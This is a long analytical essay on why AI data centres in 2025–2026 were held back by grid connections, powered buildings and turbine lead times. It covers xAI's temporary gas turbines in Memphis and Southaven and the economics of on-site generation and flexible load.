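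The paper's estimate of total AI capacity now looks less accurate. It started from an assumed 10 gigawatts worldwide in 2025, half of it in the United States, and grew by 60 to 70% a year to more than 100 gigawatts in 2030. Epoch later counted 30 gigawatts, three times that starting point, though its count includes any chips sold but not yet running. If Epoch's count is right, capacity would need to grow by only 27% a year to pass 100 gigawatts by the end of 2030.

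## 2025: grid connections and finished buildings run short

During 2025 the largest buyers of AI chips began to report that they could get chips but had too few places to run them, as forecasters had predicted. Most called this a shortage of "power", which could mean power plants, grid connections, electrical equipment or sometimes the building itself. These take anywhere from under a year to more than a decade to add.

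### The chips Microsoft could not plug in

On Microsoft's earnings call in January 2025, chief financial officer Amy Hood said, "We have been short power and space." She explained that new capacity requires space (land, buildings and infrastructure) and "kits" (the servers that go inside). Microsoft had been investing in space for three years, and Hood expected supply to roughly match near-term demand by the end of June.

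By October Microsoft expected to run short of capacity until at least June 2026, a year or more later than it had previously forecast. Speaking to analysts, Hood said again that the company had lacked "the space or the power" rather than processors, and she blamed the delay on rising demand.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made the best-known remark on the subject late in 2025, in a podcast interview alongside OpenAI's Sam Altman. The host asked whether they agreed with Jensen Huang, head of Nvidia, that there would be no glut of computing for two or three years. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft CEO says the company doesn't have enough electricity* quotes Nadella as saying that the biggest issue was power, by which he meant "the ability to get the builds done fast enough close to power". He said a company that failed at this could have "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I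 can't plug in", and that this was already his problem.

The quotation is genuine, but the headline goes further than Nadella did. He said he had no "warm shells to plug into", meaning too few buildings with a power supply, and that shortage could occur even in a country with plenty of electricity. He was also using the term loosely, since in the trade a warm shell is not yet ready for chips. He didn't say how many chips were idle, so they could have been a few weeks' deliveries or a large part of Microsoft's stock.

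Nadella had some incentive to say this, since the question was whether AI companies were buying too much, and a lack of buildings is a more comfortable explanation for idle chips than a lack of customers. But few executives want to tell shareholders that they have bought expensive hardware that is losing value while it sits unused. Hood had also given the same explanation on two earnings calls, the first nine months earlier. Microsoft's spending fits it too. In January most of the growth was in buildings and infrastructure, and by October Hood was raising spending on processors, as one would expect if the company's buildings were starting to open.

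In October Hood said that Microsoft had not really been short of processors for "the past few years". This is harder to accept than the rest of her account, because that period seems to include the packaging shortage of 2023. Nvidia may have supplied Microsoft before most other customers, in which case Microsoft's experience is weak evidence about smaller buyers.

### Amazon, CoreWeave and a claim about the whole industry

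McGeady, Majkut and colleagues (2025) extended the claim to the whole industry in *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper published in March by the Washington think tank CSIS. They called electricity the binding constraint and wrote that "hyperscalers cannot access enough electricity supply to power their existing stocks of chips". This is closer to an assertion than a finding, though people have since cited it as a finding. The paper gives no count of idle chips and names no company that held them, and none of the sources linked around the quoted sentence addresses the claim. The paper also takes the electricity shortage as its premise and proposes policies to relieve it.

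McGeady and colleagues had much better evidence in xAI's data centre in Memphis. xAI rented gas generators instead of waiting for the grid. These can be delivered by road, but they cost far more per unit of electricity than a large power plant. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) reports that the site could draw only 8 megawatts from the grid when it opened in 2024, and that xAI installed 422 megawatts of turbines. A company pays that premium only if its chips would otherwise stand idle. This shows that the grid connection was the binding constraint at one site, which is a narrower claim than the paper made.

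Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, blamed chips and servers as well as power. Early in 2025, according to The Stack, he also complained that chips were arriving late and that new hardware was yielding too few healthy servers. In July he said, "The single biggest constraint is power," and then listed chips and server yields again, according to a transcript from VectorShift (2025). A few minutes earlier, an analyst had asked whether demand or supply explained why Amazon's rivals were growing faster, and an industry-wide shortage was a convenient explanation.

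By October Jassy was less definite. Stratechery's *Amazon Earnings, AWS and OpenAI, Did Amazon Solve Groceries?* quotes him as saying that "maybe the bottleneck is power" and that it might later move to chips. He also said that Amazon was "not constrained in any way in buying Nvidia". The second statement is more useful because it rules out a chip shortage, at least for the chips Amazon bought from Nvidia. Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, had assumed that chips were short and that a power shortage was still to come.

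Amazon reported adding 3.8 gigawatts of power capacity in the twelve months to October, and Jassy's letter to shareholders gave a total of 3.9 gigawatts for calendar 2025. According to the letter, Amazon sold this capacity as fast as it could install it and still had customers it could not serve. In November it signed a $38 billion contract with OpenAI, partly for capacity that was already available. Thompson wondered whether Amazon had unused Nvidia chips, but thought it more likely that Amazon was giving OpenAI new capacity ahead of other customers.

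The clearest evidence comes from the accounts of CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips. Its *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) reports that an outside developer delivered data centres late. The value of equipment and buildings that CoreWeave had paid for but not yet put into service rose by $2.8 billion in three months, to $6.9 billion. The company warned that the delay would reduce its fourth-quarter results and moved most of the quarter's remaining capital spending into 2026.

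The size of this backlog is plausible. At Epoch AI's estimate of $30 billion of hardware per gigawatt of server power, $6.9 billion would buy about 230 megawatts. CoreWeave had 590 megawatts running and expected to pass 850 by the end of the year, an increase of at least 260. The two figures are only roughly comparable, since part of the $6.9 billion was construction rather than servers, but they suggest that much of the equipment for the next quarter's growth was waiting for data centre space.

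Michael Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, gave a different cause from Jassy. "There's plenty of power right now," he said, and he expected that to last a couple of years. He said the difficulty was the powered shell. It suited him to blame a supplier, but CoreWeave's accounts bore out the bad news he was reporting. The two men may not have disagreed much, since Jassy was speaking of power that reaches a data centre and Intrator of power that exists somewhere on the grid.

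A cloud company may also describe its shortage differently to different listeners. In January 2026 C.C. Wei, the head of TSMC, told analysts about his conversations with the cloud companies that buy his customers' chips. They said they had planned their power supply five or six years ahead and that TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* takes this as an admission that chips were the real shortage, but a company that wants more wafers has reason to tell TSMC it is short of them, just as a company with slow sales growth has reason to tell investors it is short of power. The main shortage may also have been changing by then. For 2025, the strongest evidence is CoreWeave's accounts and Microsoft's repeated statements, and both point to a shortage of buildings with a working power supply.

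### Three shortages called "power"

A shortage of generation means a region has too few power plants able to run when demand is highest. A shortage of connections means the lines and substations between the plants and the data centre cannot carry the extra load, or the grid operator has not yet worked out whether they can. A shortage of electrical equipment means factories cannot deliver transformers, switchgear (the breakers and switches that control and isolate circuits) or turbines when builders want them.

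Each of these shortages can cause another. If the transformer for a new substation arrives late, the utility will connect its customer late. A new power plant needs a turbine and then its own grid connection. But the shortages call for different remedies, and a region may have one without the others. Intrator's claim of "plenty of power" could have been true of generation in the same month that his developer was waiting for a substation.

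### How an interconnection study works

Connecting a large data centre changes the flow of electricity across the surrounding grid and can overload a line or transformer far from the site. The grid operator therefore studies each request before approving it. Works in Progress describes a process that is roughly the same on every major US grid:

1. The developer of a data centre or power plant files a request and takes a place in the queue. Data centres and power plants have separate but similar queues.
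2. Engineers carry out a system impact study. They add the project to a computer model of the grid, simulate the hours of highest demand and look for parts that would overload. They then estimate what it would cost to upgrade them.
3. The developer sees the cost and decides whether to go on. Almost 40% of the withdrawals between 2020 and 2023 came at this point.
4. The operator works out how to join the project physically to the grid and quotes a price for that too.
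5. If the developer accepts, the two sign an interconnection agreement, and the utility starts building the upgrades.

For power plants that signed grid connection agreements in 2023, the median time from request to signature was 34 months. The median plant connected in 2023 had waited 55 months, compared with less than 20 in 2005. These are different groups of projects, so the gap between the two 2023 figures doesn't measure construction time exactly, but construction evidently adds a good deal to the wait. Figures on how long data centres wait come mostly from utilities and landlords, and are less systematic.

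Much of the delay comes from the order in which operators do the studies. They study each project on the assumption that everyone ahead of it in the queue will build. In a hypothetical case, a line can carry 1,000 megawatts and carries 700 at the yearly peak. Three data centres of 200 megawatts each ask to connect. The first fits, because it brings the load to 900. The second would bring it to 1,100, so its developer must pay for an upgrade that adds 500 megawatts. The third then fits within the enlarged line, and its developer pays nothing.

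If the first developer drops out, the second data centre fits without any upgrade, so the engineers have to redo its study. Without the upgrade, the third would overload the line, so its developer receives an unexpected bill. Because the costs of both remaining projects have changed, either developer may withdraw too. Works in Progress reports an extreme case in which a restudy raised the bill for a 242-megawatt wind farm from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm had started operating.

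### Why speculative requests fill the queue

Connection requests cost so little to file that developers have withdrawn 72% of those submitted since 2000. Regulators set up the queue in the early 2000s, when the grid had plenty of spare capacity and their main worry was that utilities would favour their own power plants. Handling requests in order of arrival, for almost no fee, looked simple and fair. Today the system rewards developers for filing early, before they have a customer, and for filing the same project in several places to see which connection is cheapest.

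As the queue grows, developers find it harder to predict what a connection will cost or when it will come, so they file more requests as insurance, which lengthens the queue further. By October 2025 data centres were asking to connect 143.5 gigawatts to ERCOT, the grid that serves most of Texas, where record demand from all customers was 85.9 gigawatts. If data centres withdrew at the same rate as other projects have since 2000, about 40 gigawatts would remain. The queue therefore greatly overstates demand, but the remaining requests would still equal nearly half the record.

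Grid operators have responded by raising deposits and requiring developers to prove they have land and to disclose duplicate requests. The largest change has been the cluster study, in which engineers model many projects together and divide the cost of shared upgrades among them. If the three data centres in the example had been studied this way, one departure would have mattered less. Even so, the backlog has kept growing. Works in Progress blames the first-come, first-served rule and proposes that developers bid for places in a faster queue. Developers would then bid little for projects they know are likely to fail. PJM and two other large grid operators, MISO and SPP, have proposed ways to let some projects move ahead, but they would choose the projects by official criteria instead of price.

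ERCOT moves power plants through its queue faster than any other US grid operator. It lets a plant start before the utility finishes grid upgrades, as long as the plant shuts down when the lines are full. Other grids offer this too, but developers there choose the slower, guaranteed connection for 87% of the capacity they request. A plant without guaranteed access loses the payments those grids make to generators for being available when demand is high.

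### Short at the peak, not over the year

Over a full year, US power plants could generate more electricity than the country uses. Data centres used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4% of the national total, which implies a total of 4,000 terawatt-hours and average demand of about 457 gigawatts. The country's power plants have a nameplate capacity of 1,318 gigawatts. Wind and solar plants can't run on demand, but coal plants can, and McGeady and colleagues report that the coal fleet produced 42% of its maximum output in 2023, down from 61% in 2014. If today's 188 gigawatts of coal plants returned to the 2014 rate, they would generate about 310 terawatt-hours more each year, well above what all US data centres used in 2023.

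None of this helps on the hottest afternoon of the summer, when the grid operator is already counting on those plants. Data centres keep running then, so each new one raises the peak. To estimate how much the country's power plants could supply at such times, McGeady and colleagues counted only the share of each plant type's nameplate capacity that PJM credits. Nameplate capacity had grown by 172 gigawatts since 2010. The credited capacity had not grown, and may have shrunk, because utilities had closed coal plants credited at 84% and built solar plants credited at 13% and wind farms at 34%. Few people noticed because demand had barely grown either. PJM's percentages don't fit every region, and McGeady and colleagues call the adjustment rough, but they are probably right about the direction.

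McGeady and colleagues conclude that America has effectively no spare capacity, and that every new gigawatt of data centres needs a matching gigawatt of dependable supply in the same region. Works in Progress argues that America has the electricity and that "the problem is getting it to them". They agree about how much energy is available over a year, but disagree about whether there is enough power at peak demand. The evidence on the peak favours McGeady and colleagues, at least in the most crowded regions. PJM's July 2026 auction fell short of its reliability requirement, and ERCOT forecasts that it will lack the power to meet demand in summer 2028.

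But the queue is partly causing the shortage of plants. Many gigawatts of renewable projects have waited five years or more to connect to PJM. The cost of a year's capacity rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in one auction, and connecting 30% of those projects would have cut the $14.7 billion bill by 63%, according to Works in Progress. Faster connections would therefore get data centres onto the grid sooner and give the grid more power to supply them.

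The grid also has spare capacity for most of the year. Utilities size lines for a peak that lasts a few hours, and in Texas 42% of capacity went unused for half the time in 2024. A data centre that could reduce its demand during those hours would need far less new equipment.

### How long each input takes

*Data centers in Nvidia's hometown stand empty awaiting power* (Gittelsohn and Ma, 2025) quotes Jordan Sadler, a spokesman for the data-centre landlord Digital Realty, as saying that a three-year wait for electricity was "generally consistent" with most of the United States. The often-quoted figure of seven years for Northern Virginia dates from 2024, when Dominion Energy, the local utility, expected connection times for large data centres to grow by one to three years, with some reaching seven. McGeady and colleagues cite a news report from the same year, so their figure is probably not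 independent of Dominion's. Seven years is the longest wait on one of the busiest grids and is not typical even of Virginia.

According to Epoch AI's 2024 figures, building a new transmission line takes several times as long as getting a transformer, so a developer's wait depends on which upgrades the impact study identifies. If the project needs only a bigger substation, the developer mostly waits for equipment and construction crews. If it needs a new long-distance line, the wait can last longer than several generations of chips.

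The queue for gas turbines has grown longer. In March 2025 McGeady and colleagues found that the three main manufacturers, GE Vernova, Siemens and Mitsubishi, had filled their order books past 2028. Building a gas plant can take as little as a year, but they expected a plant with equipment ordered then to open in 2030 or later. Martucci (2026) reported in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* that by July 2026 GE Vernova alone had a backlog of 116 gigawatts and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031, four and a half to five and a half years away. Even if construction took only a year, a plant with one of those turbines would open in about 2032.

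Manufacturers benefit from a long backlog because it persuades customers to reserve turbines early and pay more, but customers who reserve out of fear of a shortage may never build the power plants. Orders have recently slowed but remain strong, according to Industrial Info Resources' *GE Vernova Touts Strong, if Slower, Gas Turbine Orders*. Industrial Info Resources tracks more than $55 billion of projects that use GE Vernova equipment, only about $15 billion of it in the United States and Canada, so American data centres are competing for turbines with utilities around the world.

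In early 2025, government data showed nearly 30 gigawatts of gas plants due to open in the United States by 2030. A broader S&P survey that included less certain projects showed more than 70. A gigawatt of critical IT power needs about 1.7 gigawatts of combined-cycle plant, so these plants would support roughly 18 to 41 gigawatts of servers even if nobody else used them. McGeady and colleagues expected more than 80 gigawatts of data centres to open by 2030. The industry built gas plants much faster in the early 2000s, when it did not face today's wait for turbines.

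Keeping old plants open is quicker than building new ones. When a coal plant closes, a utility has to replace it before it can offer new supply to a data centre, so each postponed retirement frees a new plant for new customers. In 2023, forecasters still expected 70 to 100 gigawatts of coal plants to retire by 2035. Postponing retirements helps only temporarily, because 70% of the coal fleet is at least forty years old.

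Nuclear power will take longer still. Constellation, the largest US nuclear operator, agreed in 2024 to restart a closed reactor at Three Mile Island for Microsoft. As of March 2025, the 835-megawatt reactor was due to restart in 2028. Few other closed reactors are in good enough condition to restart. Upgrades at working plants might add 3 gigawatts. CSIS expected the first of several new, smaller reactor designs to be ready around 2030, but not to supply significant power until the mid-2030s, because operators will need time to learn from the first reactors.

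The building is the quickest part, and the fastest builders have finished one in under a year. Ordinary projects take longer, and CoreWeave expected to need 12 to 24 months to bring most of its 2.9 gigawatts of contracted power into service.

| Input | Lead time | Date of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre building | under 1 year at the fastest; 1–2 years for most of CoreWeave's contracted capacity | 2025 | CoreWeave (contracted capacity) |
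| Large transformer | up to 2 years | 2024 | Epoch AI |
| Grid connection for a data centre, most of the US | about 3 years | 2025 | Digital Realty, in Gittelsohn and Ma |
| Grid connection for a data centre, Northern Virginia | up to 7 years | 2024 | Dominion, in Gittelsohn and Ma |
| Restart of a closed nuclear reactor | about 4 years | 2025 | CSIS |
| Grid connection for a power plant | 4.6 years (median) | 2023 | Works in Progress |
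| Large gas turbine | 4.5–5.5 years | July 2026 | Martucci |
| New gas plant, including the wait for a turbine | about 5 years or more | March 2025 | McGeady and colleagues |
| Transmission line | about 10 years | 2024 | Epoch AI |
| New nuclear plants in significant numbers | about 10 years | 2025 | CSIS |

A developer can pursue most of these at the same time, so the slowest one sets the opening date. If the building takes one year, the transformer two and the grid connection three, the data centre opens after three years. Developers who cannot wait for the connection usually try to generate power on site.

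### What keeps a finished building dark

Two data centres in Santa Clara, California, where Nvidia has its headquarters, stood empty in November 2025 because they were waiting for power, Gittelsohn and Ma reported. The city's utility was still carrying out a $450 million upgrade of its system, which it expected to finish in 2028. Digital Realty applied to build one of the data centres in 2019, and Stack Infrastructure sought planning approval for the other in 2021. Each is meant to support 48 megawatts of critical IT power. Stack was offering 12 of its 48 megawatts for immediate lease and expected more power by 2027.

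These two California buildings could not open until the local network could carry their load, but they did not need a new power plant. A shortage of generation usually has an effect earlier, when a utility decides whether it can take on a new customer, and it raises prices and thins reserves across a whole region. No particular building lost power when PJM's auction fell short. Late equipment can delay the connection, if the utility is waiting for a transformer, or the building itself, if the developer is waiting for switchgear.

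Neither Santa Clara building was quite finished. GovTech reported that Digital Realty had completed the exterior of its building but installed no equipment. "Sometimes we're a little early," Sadler said. "But we're typically not late." Finishing only the shell was sensible, because a bare shell makes up only 20 to 25% of the final cost. Digital Realty's fully equipped US sites cost about $13.3 million per megawatt on average, so a 48-megawatt data centre would cost about $640 million, of which the shell would account for $130 to $160 million. The owner can build the shell early, so as not to miss the connection, and hold back the other half a billion dollars until the utility gives a firm date.

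Empty buildings are therefore a poor guide to how much more computing would be possible if electricity suddenly became available. If the utility had supplied power to Digital Realty's site the next day, the company would still have had to install its transformers, batteries and cooling before it could run any servers. The two buildings were also small, and their likely tenants were local cloud customers who need fast responses, not AI developers training large models. Those developers were building in Texas, Louisiana and other states where they hoped to get power sooner.

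## 2024 to 2026: generating power on site and other ways around the grid

Developers facing a three-year wait for a grid connection looked for ways to open sooner. Many chose to generate power from gas on site, others offered to use less power when the grid was busy, and almost all tried to build faster. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was the first to use on-site gas and has used it most extensively. SpaceX acquired xAI in 2026 and made it part of a division called SpaceXAI.

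### xAI in Memphis

According to Musk, building a data centre from scratch could have taken up to two years, so xAI searched for an empty factory. Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* reports that the company found one in South Memphis, Tennessee, where Electrolux had once made appliances. Work on the site, now called Colossus 1, began in June 2024. The site's grid connection was tiny, so xAI rented gas turbines and engines that came by truck. Pandey and colleagues report that xAI built a cluster of 100,000 processors in four months.

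At least 16 turbines with a capacity of 105 megawatts were in place by 12 June, according to Pallone (2026), a letter to Musk from the senior Democrat on the House energy committee. None had an air permit. The county health department said temporary turbines did not need one, according to The Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines*. Officials later cited an exemption for equipment that runs for up to 364 days. Lawyers for the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, replied that no such exemption covered turbines and that the 364 days had passed anyway, Fortune (2025) reported.

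xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines in January 2025. That spring the same lawyers had the site photographed from the air and counted 35, which could together produce up to 421 megawatts. The county granted the permit on 2 July. It covered up to 247 megawatts, according to *xAI gets permits for 15 natural gas generators at Memphis data center*, and Tri-State Defender reports that the turbines were to have catalytic equipment to remove nitrogen oxides, a main cause of smog. The Greater Memphis Chamber, a business group that welcomed the decision, described the turbines as emergency backup. Developers call this arrangement bridge power: generators run the site until the utility delivers a larger connection, then stay on as backup. The NAACP (2025) announced an appeal two weeks after the permit.

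By then xAI was already building Colossus 2. It had bought a warehouse in Memphis in March 2025, a few hundred metres north of the Mississippi border. In July an affiliate bought a former power station site on the other side, in Southaven. The gas burns in Mississippi and the electricity crosses into Tennessee, so Mississippi decides on the air permit. Its regulator told xAI that the turbines were exempt because each sat on a trailer and would stay less than a year. The number then grew far beyond the original plan:

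| Date | Temporary turbines at Southaven | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025, planned | 16 | |
| End of August 2025 | 18 | |
| Early 2026 | 27 | 495 MW |
| May 2026 | 57 | |
| June 2026 | 60 | 1,445 MW |
| July 2026 | 69 | 1,775 MW |

Most of these counts come from court exhibits that Pallone cites. The July figures are from Scientific American, which also gives a lower state count of 46 for May, so the dates are less certain than the growth. xAI had publicly acknowledged only 27 turbines. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*, reported 59 based on emails between regulators and xAI's consultants.

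In March 2026 Mississippi's permit board unanimously approved a permanent plant with 41 turbines and 1.2 gigawatts of capacity. More than 300 people had come to the public hearing, and every speaker opposed the plant. But the plant was late. On 30 July, just before the first temporary turbines reached their 12-month limit, the state agreed that 13 temporary turbines could run until the end of the year. The newest temporary turbines may stay until July 2027, almost two years after the first arrived.

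Residents' most immediate complaint is the noise. An acoustics firm calculated that low-frequency sound from the plant could be four to 16 times as loud as the usual background in a quiet suburb, and neighbours have filed a class action over lost sleep and falling property values. The turbines' contribution to air pollution is harder to measure. One family's monitors showed fine particles above the federal daily standard about a third of the time, but could not separate turbine emissions from other sources. The project's supporters point to more than $20 billion of investment in Southaven, and the mayor expected about $60 million in extra public revenue and more than 100 jobs.

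The NAACP sued xAI under the Clean Air Act in April 2026 and estimated that the first 27 turbines could emit 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The Justice Department sided with xAI, arguing that cutting off the power would harm national security. *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026) reports that the department also filed a claim against the NAACP to establish its power to end the suit. In October the court refused a government bid to end the suit. On 30 October Judge Debra Brown also refused xAI's request to dismiss the case and ruled that the turbines are not exempt as "mobile sources", according to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026). She accepted that the state had told xAI its view, but said this did not bind the court, and the case continues.

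An order to switch off the turbines would cost the owner of Colossus far more than the possible fines. The NAACP seeks up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation every day for a year, the maximum would be about $1.2 billion, slightly less than the $1.25 billion Anthropic has agreed to pay each month for capacity at Colossus 1 and 2.

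### What developers can buy

xAI rented because the queue for new equipment was long. Other developers have had to choose among several kinds of generator. An aeroderivative turbine is a jet engine adapted for use on the ground. An industrial turbine runs at lower temperatures, which makes it cheaper to maintain but slower to start and less efficient. Reciprocating engines work like car engines on a much larger scale. Fuel cells make electricity from natural gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it. Pandey and colleagues compared their costs and lead times in December 2025. The engine maker INNIO's output comes from Holbrook and colleagues.

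| Equipment | Full cost per kilowatt | Delivery | Installation | Yearly output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroderivative turbines | $1,700–2,000 | 18–36 months | 2–4 weeks | GE Vernova plans 24 GW and Siemens Energy makes about 20 GW, counting all their gas turbines |
| Industrial turbines | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months | Similar small units take weeks | Caterpillar's Solar brand averaged 0.6 GW in 2020–2024 |
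| Reciprocating engines | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months | Up to 10 months for the larger types | INNIO made 3.5 GW in 2025 and plans about 10 GW by 2030 |
| Fuel cells | $3,000–4,000 | Depends on Bloom Energy, the main maker | A few weeks | Bloom plans a rate of 2 GW by the end of 2026 |

A large combined-cycle plant uses its exhaust heat to make steam for a second turbine, so it burns much less fuel per unit of electricity. But it takes about two years to build after the turbine arrives, and most developers have judged that too slow.

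Turbine makers have been cautious about expanding because they remember the last boom. GE shipped more than 60 gigawatts in 2001, but between 2017 and 2022 both GE and Siemens had years below 10. Four Western firms make most turbine blades, which need rare alloys and extremely precise machining, and those firms also supply jet engines. Reciprocating engines run cooler and mostly use ordinary metals, and data centres face less competition for them because utilities seldom buy them. Orders have therefore shifted towards engines, and 22 manufacturers now have large orders for off-grid data centres, up from 12 a year earlier. Turbines remain so scarce that one buyer paid 16% above the contract price to take over another buyer's delivery slot, or 46% counting all costs.

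Many developers take whatever generating equipment can be delivered first. For a 200-megawatt plant beside Meta's data centres in Ohio, the energy company Williams installed 30 turbines and engines of four different models. Together they can produce 306 megawatts. The extra capacity covers breakdowns and maintenance, because the plant has no grid connection to fall back on. The US grid is available 99.93% of the time, which leaves about six hours a year without power. Pandey and colleagues calculate that to supply 200 megawatts that reliably, a developer would need twenty-six 11-megawatt engines or nine 30-megawatt turbines.

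Solar panels with batteries need no fuel or turbines, but running a data centre through the night takes a great many of both. The cloud company Crusoe and the battery recycler Redwood Materials run a data centre in Nevada on 12 megawatts of panels and 63 megawatt-hours of used car batteries, with the grid as backup. They reported 99.2% availability over seven months, or about 70 hours a year without power. In a sunny place, panels average roughly a quarter of their rated output over day and night. One gigawatt of constant power would therefore take about 4 gigawatts of panels, and 16 hours of storage would take 16 gigawatt-hours of batteries, over 250 times the Nevada site's capacity. The table above leaves out solar because its cost per kilowatt depends mainly on how many cloudy days the batteries have to cover. Panel supply is less of a problem, since CSIS reports that the United States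 installed 30 gigawatts of solar in 2024.

### Why buyers pay for speed

On-site power usually costs more than grid power, but Patel argues that this hardly matters to an AI company. He said that even if generating equipment cost $3,500 per kilowatt instead of the $1,500 for a combined-cycle plant, an H100 would cost only a few cents more an hour to own and run. If the price of power doubled, the hourly cost would rise from $1.40 to $1.50.

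Working out the extra cost per chip tests the first claim. Each H100 needs 1,389 watts of critical IT power, and an off-grid site needs about 1.5 kilowatts of generators for each kilowatt of IT load, so each chip needs about 2.1 kilowatts of generators. At $2,000 more per kilowatt, that adds about $4,200 per chip. Spread over the five-year chip life behind Patel's $1.40, the extra cost is 9.5 cents an hour. Spread over a generator's 20-year life, it is 2.4 cents, or 5.6 cents with interest at 10%. "A few cents" is therefore right if the generators outlast the chips and there is still demand for the generators' power.

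The second claim depends on the starting price of electricity. With Patel's allowance of 20 to 30% for cooling and losses, each H100 draws about 1.74 kilowatts at full load. Doubling the price of power would add:

| Starting price per kilowatt-hour | Added cost per H100-hour | New total |
|---|---|---|
| 6 cents | 10 cents | $1.50 |
| 8 cents | 14 cents | $1.54 |
| 10 cents | 17 cents | $1.57 |

Patel's ten cents corresponds to cheap power, at about 6 cents a kilowatt-hour. Even at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, the total cost rises by only 12%, and the highest rents he knew of, $2.40 an hour, would still leave a large margin. This increase should not be added to the one for more expensive generators, because a higher power price may already include their cost. Newer chips do not change the result much. SemiAnalysis estimates that 200 megawatts of cooling can serve about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200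 processors, or 1.8 kilowatts each. That is about 30% more than an H100 needs, but a GB200 does far more work.

Opening early is worth much more than the extra cost of the generators. At $2,000 more per kilowatt, that extra cost is about $600 million for a 200-megawatt site. Pandey and colleagues estimate that an AI cloud brings in $10 to $12 million of revenue a year per megawatt, so the company recovers the $600 million if it opens three to four months sooner. This counts revenue rather than profit, but a company that has already bought its chips bears most of the other costs while it waits.

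The argument explains why AI companies outbid other buyers, but not how much equipment is available. When one developer pays a premium for another's turbine slot, the total supply stays the same. Supply grows only when higher prices lead manufacturers to expand.

### About 3 gigawatts running, 75 ordered

Delivery of on-site power is far behind orders. In the newest count, from September 2026, Holbrook and colleagues put the US data centres running on behind-the-meter power at about 3 gigawatts of critical IT power, compared with 75 gigawatts of binding orders. They describe the 3 gigawatts in one passage as already running and in another as the total for the end of the year, so the September figure may have been lower. If the 75 gigawatts is the nameplate capacity of the generators, it would support about 50 gigawatts of servers.

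Part of this gap exists because many of the orders are recent, with about 20 gigawatts placed in the second quarter of 2026 alone. The 3-gigawatt total also depends heavily on one company. Colossus 2 had 946 megawatts of critical IT power in November, so it could account for close to a third of that total, depending on how much grid power it uses. In June 2026 Ontiveros and colleagues wrote that the grid still served most US data centres, though they expected on-site power to supply more than half of each year's new data centres by 2028.

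Air permitting is one of several things that can hold up a project after the generators are on order. A plant that could emit more than 250 tons a year of any one pollutant generally needs a full federal review, with air-quality modelling and public comment. Regulators assume that the plant runs at full power all year. Holbrook and colleagues calculate that even fairly clean gas generators, emitting 0.1 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour, reach that limit at about 259 megawatts. The limit is lower in areas that already fail federal air standards, such as Dallas and Houston, where it is 25 tons a year.

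xAI avoided the review by calling its turbines temporary, a route that is closing for turbines. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency reaffirmed that even portable turbines count as stationary sources. Portable reciprocating engines that stay for less than a year are still exempt.

The developers of Project Jupiter, an Oracle campus in New Mexico, split its power plant into two, each designed to emit just under the limit of 250 tons. One half could have emitted 521 tons of nitrogen oxides, and the developers asked for a legal cap of 248.9. The state said it could not enforce a cap so close to the limit, and they lowered it to 245. After more than 7,000 public comments and a decision to hold a hearing, they withdrew the applications in April 2026 and redesigned the plant around fuel cells, which would cut emissions to about 37 tons. In August the state's Supreme Court halted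 the new permit process. In Texas, by contrast, a proposed 560-megawatt fuel-cell plant got its permit in 26 days for a $900 fee, though a permit that cheap is weak evidence that the plant will be built.

Project Jupiter also lacks gas. Its pipeline was due in August 2026 but had no approved route by then. The pipeline company now gives a date of February 2027, and Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May. The United States produces plenty of gas, but a developer needs a pipeline with spare capacity and a contract for firm delivery. Even 13 miles of new pipe for power plants that will serve Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana will take 19 months from application to first gas. Getting gas is easier in Texas because a pipeline that stays within the state needs no federal certificate and some developers build their own.

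Opposition has also moved beyond individual sites. Scientific American reports that at least 15 states have considered restricting or pausing new data centres, and that about half of these proposals have failed. In July 2026, New York became the first state to pause large new data centres statewide, by executive order. Memphis's city council gave initial approval to a pause in August.

Plants that clear these obstacles still have to work without a grid. AI training makes a site's power demand jump up and down several times a second. At Colossus 1 the swings reached 10 to 20 megawatts, enough to wear out turbine shafts, and xAI added 150 megawatts of batteries to smooth them. Without a grid, a site must also supply its own surge of current to trip a breaker during a short circuit. Turbines and engines can produce five to ten times their normal current, but batteries, solar panels and fuel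 cells can produce at most about twice theirs. A site that relies on those three sources needs extra machines to make its breakers work safely.

### Using less power for a few hours a year

A data centre that cuts its power use during the few hours of peak demand can also connect without new power plants. If the most a region has ever supplied is 100 gigawatts and other customers need 97 on a hot afternoon, 5 gigawatts of new data centres would have to cut their use by 2 gigawatts. They would run at full power for most of the year.

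In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated how much load could connect on these terms. They took several years of hourly demand for 22 grid regions, which cover 95% of US peak demand, and assumed that each region could supply no more than its past seasonal peaks. They then added a constant new load and calculated how much of its energy use would have to be cut to keep total demand from exceeding those peaks. They increased the new load until the cuts reached a set share of the energy it would use in a year without them.

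| Share of yearly energy given up | New load that could connect |
|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW |
| 0.5% | 98 GW |
| 1% | 126 GW |

Giving up 0.25% of a year's energy equals a complete shutdown of 22 hours, though the cuts would be partial and spread over about 85 hours. If each gigawatt earns $10 to $12 billion a year, the lost computing would cost about $25 to $30 million per gigawatt, far less than the cost of opening a year late.

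The estimate covers power plants but not the lines and substations that deliver their power. A data centre behind an overloaded substation would still have to wait, and such local limits caused many of the delays of 2025. The estimate also assumes that plants available at the old peak will be available whenever the new load needs them, although operators schedule repairs for quieter months. The 76 gigawatts is therefore closer to an upper limit for that level of cuts than to a forecast.

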